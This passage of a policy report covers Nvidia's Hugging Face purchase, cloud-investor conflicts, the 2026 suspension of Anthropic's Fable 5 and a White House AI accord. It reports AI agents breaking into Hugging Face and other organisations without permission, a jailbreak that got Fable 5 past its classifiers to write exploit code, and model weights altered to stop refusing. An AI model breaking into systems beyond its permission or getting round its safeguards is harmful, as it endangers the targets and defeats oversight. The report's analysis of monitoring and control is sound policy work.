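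Something similar could happen at Hugging Face without any misconduct by Nvidia. If AMD's engineers stopped sharing plans with Hugging Face because they feared Nvidia would see them, Hugging Face would have less time to prepare for AMD's next chip. New models would then run better on Nvidia's chips at first, which would give customers a reason to choose Nvidia. Rivals might take this as confirmation of their suspicions and share even less. A credible firewall set up before the deal closes would therefore be more useful than an investigation afterwards.

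Delangue and his critics are partly talking about different layers: models and chips. Google and OpenAI are designing their own chips, so Nvidia gains when other companies and governments run open models on its processors. If Nvidia spends heavily on the hub, more people may be able to do without OpenAI's or Google's models, which would spread power over models but make many of those people more dependent on Nvidia for chips. Delangue is probably right about models as long as Nvidia keeps funding the hub. The critics have the better case about chips, where Nvidia's share is already far above the levels that worry competition authorities.

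### The hub as a point of safety oversight

Hugging Face has for several years scanned uploaded files with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Model files need special attention because many older ones use a format called pickle, which can run commands as soon as someone opens the file. A malicious file presented as a language model could steal the user's passwords. Hugging Face lists the functions that a pickle file would call and warns users about suspicious ones. Its engineers also developed safetensors, a format that stores the model's numbers and a description of them but no commands.

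These checks protect the person who downloads a model, but they can't show whether the model would help that person attack someone else. A model that contains no malicious code may still give excellent advice on breaking into a hospital's network. Someone has to run the model and test its answers to find out whether it does.

Testing every model this way would be unaffordable. If testing one model cost $1,000, an invented figure, testing 3 million would cost $3 billion, or 20 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. Testing only the 1,000 most downloaded models would cost $1 million. Hugging Face could pay for that without Nvidia, so a lack of money does not fully explain why such tests aren't done. The harder questions are which tests to use and what to do with a model that fails.

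Developers can use gated downloads to restrict who gets a model. Users must share a username and email address, and sometimes accept terms or answer questions, before getting the files. The developer chooses whether to approve each request by hand or approve everyone automatically. Gating gives the developer a record of who downloaded a model but little control after that, since an approved user can pass on a copy.

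Hugging Face can also remove a model that breaks its content rules, or disable the model's downloads. It did so in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model whose creator had trained it on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum. Users report content they object to, and Hugging Face's staff decide whether to act. These measures help most when staff take them before many people have copied the model.

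The rules permit many models without safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, anyone willing to rent the computing power can download versions of leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose published weights have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Tom's Hardware adds that security researchers use such models to find weaknesses without depending on a company's cloud service. Banning the models from a hub would make that work harder, and determined criminals could still look for copies elsewhere.

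Most well-known models come with a model card, a page describing what the model is for, how its developer trained it and where it performs badly. Hugging Face supplies a template, but the developer writes the card and can leave out unflattering information. A developer's claim that its model passed a safety test is only as reliable as the developer, unless someone repeats the test.

Open weights let outsiders repeat safety tests. A university laboratory can download a model, test it on its own computers and publish the results without the developer's permission. Researchers can also use Hugging Face's public records to see how many people download a model and which models other developers have built from it. If a test revealed a dangerous flaw, those records would help them find other models that might have inherited it.

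Nvidia has said little about what it would do with any of these functions. Its announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation but includes no budget, staff numbers or testing standard. In a statement to a committee in Washington after returning as chief executive, Huang called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models. In the passages Tom's Hardware reports, he did not connect this to a particular rule for Hugging Face. The promises about uploads and downloads do not clearly cover the public records that researchers use, and a new owner could restrict access to those records while leaving every model available.

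Nvidia might spend more on security, which would be valuable after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It would also have commercial reasons to leave popular models online, since people need chips to run them. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, says Nvidia told investors that government restrictions on open-source models could harm the platform. The two companies already agree on this issue. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang and Delangue had signed a letter, along with more than twenty other companies, urging the US government to support open models.

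But the government might find it easier to pressure the hub after the sale. Nvidia needs official permission to export its best chips to some countries, whereas Hugging Face has no comparable business to protect. If officials asked Nvidia to remove Chinese models, it might agree in the hope of getting better treatment on exports. The removals could include some dangerous models, but also harmless ones that compete with American products.

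### The reviews after October 2026

Justice Department officials have asked whether owning the hub would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI reaches its users, according to a Reuters report covered in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 28 October 2026). They are also examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals or gain leverage over them (Mint, *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*). All four kinds of favouritism could matter to those questions.

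Reuters based its report on two unnamed sources. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department routinely asks companies for their views when evaluating a merger, as NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face* notes, so the questions do not show that it plans to sue. No later step in the US review appears to have become public by early December.

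The European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not appear to have announced reviews by then either. Hugging Face's low revenue is an obstacle to an EU review, as Run:ai's was. Under the main test in the EU Merger Regulation, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million of revenue within the EU. Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide. It is also unlikely to meet an alternative test, which requires more than €100 million within the EU, spread across several countries.

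Germany and Austria can review some mergers based on price. Germany's threshold is €400 million, and the company being bought must have substantial operations there. If Hugging Face meets that condition, Germany could ask the European Commission to take the case under Article 22. The request would rest on an ordinary national threshold, so it would avoid the argument about call-in powers that Nvidia is making in the Run:ai case.

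A 2025 rule change lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority review a merger even if the two companies do not compete, provided that one has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK revenue, and the other has a sufficient link to the country. Nvidia may well meet the market share and revenue thresholds through its chips. China can demand a review of deals below its normal thresholds, and the Mellanox case suggests it might use such a review to bargain with the United States.

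Any authority that turns Nvidia's promises into binding conditions will have to decide how they apply to dangerous models. Nvidia has committed to let people "upload and download models and datasets of their choosing", consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices. If an authority made this a legal duty and Nvidia then removed a competitor's model because it helped users write malicious software, the competitor could complain that Nvidia had broken the condition. If the authority allowed a safety exception, Nvidia could misuse it to remove rivals' models, unless someone independent could examine the model and judge whether it was dangerous. Competition authorities don't normally have staff who can do that.

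## Cloud companies that house and fund AI developers

Nvidia wants to own Hugging Face outright. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power from these companies. A government that asked cloud companies to monitor frontier developers would therefore rely largely on the developers' shareholders.

### How the money moves

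A cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to spend a large part of the money on that company's cloud. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this circular spending. The cloud company may also get a share of the developer's revenue, early access to its models, or information about its technology and finances.

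Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer spends $8 billion of it renting the investor's servers. If each dollar of rent costs the cloud company 60 cents to provide, it makes $3.2 billion on the rental. Its net outlay is

I − S(1 − c)

where I is the investment, S is the developer's spending and c is the cost of providing a dollar's worth of computing. Here that comes to $6.8 billion for shares with a price of $10 billion. If the developer fails, the investor has lost $6.8 billion, provided the developer would otherwise have rented from someone else. The cloud company can also report $8 billion in sales, although the money was originally its own.

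Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. By the end of 2025 it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised and held about 27% of the company, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a Microsoft filing. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That is about twice what Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the previous December. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. Microsoft does not publish its profit on these sales, so outsiders can't work out its net outlay. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays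 an analysis of company filings that traces about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

The $250 billion commitment implies a lot of growth. At last year's rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even if OpenAI spent that much on Azure every year, it would need five years to use up the commitment.

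In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company as long as it launches its products on Azure first, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft will continue to receive 20% of OpenAI's product revenue until 2030, including revenue from sales on rival clouds, up to an undisclosed cap. If OpenAI sold $10 billion of services through Amazon, Microsoft could collect $2 billion without providing any servers. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales, according to WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026).

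The new terms also removed a clause that would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. The contract defined this as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The clause had given Microsoft a financial reason to dispute any claim that OpenAI had built such a system.

The Irish Times values Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at $135 billion, which is 27% of OpenAI's late-2025 valuation of $500 billion. By April 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the stake was probably worth much more, even after newer shareholders diluted it.

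Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by January 2025, and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports FTC staff collected. Both have since become much larger suppliers of computing power to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could be up to half of the computing power Anthropic used. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity.

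Cloud companies have also started to invest in AI developers outside their original partnerships. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft has committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to a news report reposted on invest24. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, twice the combined maximum of the two investments.

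Money that Nvidia invests in an AI developer returns less directly than a cloud company's investment does, because the developer pays a cloud company, which then buys Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter was not binding, but it made the link between investment and chip purchases unusually explicit.

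### What the FTC could compel

The public knows little about the contracts between cloud companies and AI developers beyond what the companies choose to announce. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission order a company to answer written questions about its business and its relations with other companies, even if the agency does not suspect it of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September, and the FTC published its staff study in January 2025.

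FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and, to varying degrees, rights to consult with them, some control over them, and exclusive or preferential treatment. The contracts also left open the possibility of a cloud company buying its partner outright. The developers got computing power at a discount. Some contracts allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's businesses, and the partners planned to adapt the cloud companies' own chips to the developers' models.

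The staff worried that a developer tied to one cloud by its contract and code would find it hard to leave. They also noted that cloud companies could see a developer's finances, its customers' usage and details of how it built its models, and could use this information to improve competing products. When it released the study, the FTC pointed out that all three cloud companies develop their own AI models.

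The study has limits as evidence. Staff combined or anonymised much of what they learned to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership has which term. The information is more than two years old, and Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since then. The staff made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that the study showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, supported only part of the study. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he described AI as a possible driver of innovation and economic growth. In *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs nevertheless expected the new administration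 to look more closely at AI companies. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against any of the three partnerships since the study.

For a safety institution, the useful precedent is the power to demand the contracts between cloud companies and AI developers. An official who doesn't know that a cloud company gets 20% of a developer's revenue, or has engineers in the developer's offices, can't judge how far to trust the cloud company's reports.

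### Influence without a merger

Kirkwood recounts that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA then had to decide whether the largest of them counted as mergers. Under UK law, a company can trigger a review without owning another company if it gains material influence over that company's policy. It can trigger a second review if it later moves from influence to control.

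None of the three partnerships in the FTC's study met the UK's legal tests. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic had too little UK revenue and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Microsoft case took longest, about 15 months. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's computers.

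In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA found in September that this amounted to a merger, but approved it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The CMA could therefore probably have examined a deal like Nvidia's with Groq, if it had a sufficient connection to the UK.

These decisions may all be correct under merger law and still leave the safety problem unaddressed, because merger law depends on whether Microsoft can direct OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft can have a conflict of interest without that control, as long as it would lose money if OpenAI had to stop.

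### UK and EU investigations of cloud services

Competition authorities have also examined the cloud market itself. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market, that customers very rarely switched provider, and that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for important business software, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* puts Google's share at 10%. If Amazon and Microsoft each have the full 40%, these three shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,300, more than twice the 1,410 for the same companies worldwide.

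The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status, which would allow it to impose binding rules on their conduct. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board declined to pursue this for cloud services. It accepted voluntary commitments instead, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to reduce egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and to make their services work better with others. The board planned to review their progress after six months.

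Lower egress fees will do little to help a frontier developer switch cloud providers. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, moving ten million gigabytes of training data would cost $500,000. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so it would recover that fee by saving about 0.003% on its annual cloud bill. Its spending commitments and software written for one company's chips are much stronger reasons to stay.

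The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because it feared that Microsoft could make its products work badly with other companies' AI tools. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for this software. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has that status for cloud services.

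The European Union has gone further by opening investigations into Amazon Web Services and Azure on 18 November 2025 under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on gatekeepers, companies that many businesses need in order to reach customers. Neither cloud meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can still designate a service if it finds that the service has an entrenched position. On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. It said AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud.

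Amazon replied that it faced healthy competition and that another layer of rules might deter investment, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. The European market is less concentrated than the British one. Amazon has a 30% share and Microsoft 25%, according to Commission data cited in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026). Together, they contribute 1,525 points to the index.

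The Commission had planned to issue its decisions in November, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026). On 30 November, two people with knowledge of the matter still expected the Commission to designate both services within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision public by early December.

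If the Commission designates the clouds in December 2026, Amazon and Microsoft will have until about June 2027 to comply, some 19 months after the investigations began. They would have to make it easier for customers to move their data, and stop favouring their own products. These changes could help a developer that wants to leave Azure or one whose models compete with Microsoft's in Azure's catalogue. The duties known so far would not require either company to sell its shares in a developer or to give a safety regulator any information about that developer.

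### A shareholder as inspector

If a law required cloud companies to report dangerous training runs, Microsoft would have to report any that its engineers found at OpenAI. If a regulator then suspended OpenAI's use of Azure for 90 days, Microsoft would lose about $6 billion in revenue at last year's rate, though it would save some costs. If the news also cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake would fall in value by at least $13.5 billion.

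A company that cared only about money would report the problem if

p × F > L

where p is the chance that officials would otherwise find out, F is the fine for hiding it and L is the loss from reporting. With a 10% chance of discovery and a loss of $13.5 billion on the shares, the fine would have to exceed $135 billion. The largest total that the Commission has fined any company under the Digital Markets Act is €890 million, or about $1 billion, which Google incurred in 2026.

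Real companies have other reasons to report. Their engineers may refuse to stay quiet, and a disaster that Microsoft could have prevented would cost it more than a suspension. But the sums make it unwise to rely on fines alone.

Competition can also give a cloud company a reason to overstate the risks of a developer's work. Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of the company and sells Gemini to many of its customers. If Google reported a dangerous training run at Anthropic shortly before releasing a new Gemini model, officials would have to consider whether it was exaggerating to delay a rival. They would also have to consider whether Google was protecting its investment if it reported nothing.

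These same ties could make a cloud company a better-informed inspector. It can learn little about what a model can do from usage records alone. With access to the developer's technology, and perhaps its own engineers on site, it might recognise a dangerous capability much sooner. Microsoft may lose some of this knowledge, because OpenAI said in April that it would stop sharing frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell its products.

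Governments deal with a similar conflict in accounting, where the auditors of a US public company may not own its shares. Applying that rule to cloud companies would remove much of the conflict, but it would also deprive developers of some of their largest investors. A milder rule could require cloud companies to declare their stakes and automatically send the regulator usage records for any customer that exceeds a set amount of computing. Companies with a financial interest would then not decide whether to report. Officials could leave harder judgements, such as whether a model is dangerous, to an examiner who owns no shares in the developer or its rivals.

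### Several clouds and chips of their own

Defenders of the partnerships can fairly reply that developers no longer depend on one cloud company. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, xAI and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. If one supplier raised its prices or tried to influence research, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere, although large contracts and a worldwide chip shortage would slow the move.

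This competition makes developers safer from any one supplier, but it has done less to give regulators a disinterested one.

| Cloud company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supplier and largest shareholder | Supplier, with up to $5 billion committed |
| Amazon | Supplier, with a stake of roughly 5% | Supplier, with $8 billion invested by January 2025 |
| Google | Supplier, with no reported stake | Supplier, with $2.55 billion invested by January 2025 |

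Each of the three largest cloud companies supplies both developers and has invested or promised to invest in them, except that Google has not done so in OpenAI, a direct competitor. Regulators could compare records from several clouds to make it harder for one company to hide a large training run. But if a developer split its work among five clouds, each cloud company could honestly report nothing unusual.

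Smaller cloud companies are not always neutral either. Kirkwood notes that France's competition authority was concerned about Nvidia's investments in companies such as CoreWeave. Nvidia has also promised money to Anthropic, one of CoreWeave's customers.

OpenAI is also trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. In October 2025 it announced that it was designing its own accelerators with Broadcom and planned to install ten gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. That is more than five times the capacity of all its data centres at the end of 2025. The plan may strengthen OpenAI's position in negotiations with Nvidia and the cloud companies, but OpenAI would still need a foundry to make the chips and data centres to house them.

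If OpenAI eventually owned the buildings too, no cloud company would have to choose between its investment and its duty to report. But officials would have no outside records to check OpenAI's reports against, just as they have none for Google now.

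## United States oversight in 2026: an emergency order, a voluntary accord and state laws

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a weakness in one of Anthropic's newest models, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The researchers reported the weakness despite Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic, but this is only partial evidence that cloud companies will report on developers they own shares in. They found it by writing prompts, as any customer could have done, and not by inspecting Anthropic's work on Amazon's servers. Amazon also develops competing models, so officials could not treat it as a neutral source.

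### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, for use in defending computer systems. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation) to stop people using it for hacking.

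Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials checked the findings with the National Security Agency and asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to unnamed officials cited in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it.

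At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the PYMNTS headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

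Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

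Two weeks of private talks followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

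### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

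Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the finding of risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it calls the use of these provisions against all foreigners unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a strange basis for cutting off people with no connection to either.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely is not an export if they receive no source code or other technology. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

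Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign developer could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. But under the export rules, showing a program's object code (the version a computer runs) to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak basis for the order.

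Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted it a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether it was lawful.

### One company with the off switch

The suspension shows how quickly a government can stop a model that only one company controls. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 through its own services and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but a single letter cut off all its customers within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights on Hugging Face on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them, and the order could have stopped only the copies on Anthropic's own servers. The government's legal power would also have been weaker, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

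Stopping one company's model does not remove an ability that other models share. Anthropic tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 had written for Amazon. If that is right, a hacker who lost Fable 5 could still get this particular help elsewhere, including from Kimi K2.7, whose developer Lutnick could not easily stop with a letter.

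Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it chose the models and ran the tests. But it reports that government researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the original order, unless officials had evidence they have not published.

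Nobody had decided in advance how a test result should lead to a suspension. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, who could restore access and what criteria that person would use. They wanted answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any. When the department lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which other developers could not use as a test for their own models.

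Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A common scale would be an improvement, but Anthropic's outline does not include a score at which a government should intervene, and the companies drafting it sell or host the models whose jailbreaks it would judge.

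### Presidential regulation and the case for acting fast

The legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) named this style of government in *Presidential Regulation*, before the June order. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the term "presidential regulation" to the suspension. They summarise the criticism that such regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than laws passed by Congress or ordinary agency rules.

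All three complaints fit what happened in June. The public could read the order only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary export licence application goes to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy as well. The rules for Mythos 5 changed three times in 18 days, so a hospital or bank could not have planned around them.

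Secrecy also made it impossible to tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after Anthropic sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme concern for national security (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. A published test that applied to every developer would have made the government's motives matter much less.

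The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. Suspending a model makes sense for as long as

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the flaw is serious, h is the damage it would cause each day if it were, and c is the daily cost of the suspension. Suppose a serious flaw would cause $1 billion of damage a day and a suspension costs $50 million a day. Officials should then act on anything above a 5% chance that the flaw is serious. With a chance of 10%, waiting a week for better evidence would cost an expected $700 million in damage, while suspending the model for the week would cost $350 million.

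By the same reasoning, officials should lift the suspension once tests show the chance is below 5%. The argument supports stopping a model before testing it, but doesn't justify keeping the test secret or leaving the timetable open. The harm from a suspension also includes attacks that defenders fail to prevent. The order cut off about 200 companies that had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before criminals do.

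Kessler says the department acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option except private, one-off orders. This is a fair defence of the officials who had to decide in June, but it makes the lack of a law look worse. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

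The emergency order also put pressure on developers to cooperate with voluntary reviews. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. It said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

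### The White House accord of 29 September

After AI agents broke into several organisations' computers over the summer, the administration chose a voluntary agreement instead of turning the June experience into a rule. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

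Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevents them from getting into computer systems without permission.
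- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees their work.

Suppose a company's agents break into a hospital's network during a test. The monitoring should detect the break-in, the internal team should find out why the barriers failed, the auditor should check the repair and the board committee should make sure the repair gets done. But the hospital and the government might never hear about the break-in. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the accord because no public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that ignores them.

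The four layers are also less independent of one another than they look. The company pays the internal team, hires the auditor and chooses the committee's directors, so managers who wanted to hide a problem could influence all of them. An outside auditor is still better than none, because it has a reputation to protect and staff who could speak up.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal means of enforcement, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

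Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud companies, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day. Nvidia signed, but the four layers concern how a company controls the models it trains and uses. They do not appear to cover whom Nvidia sells chips to or, if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, which other developers' models it distributes.

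The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If a public body set the standards, the legal risk would be lower because rivals would not have to agree on them among themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

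The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton said the first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

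Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee will "aim" to have met to review compliance.

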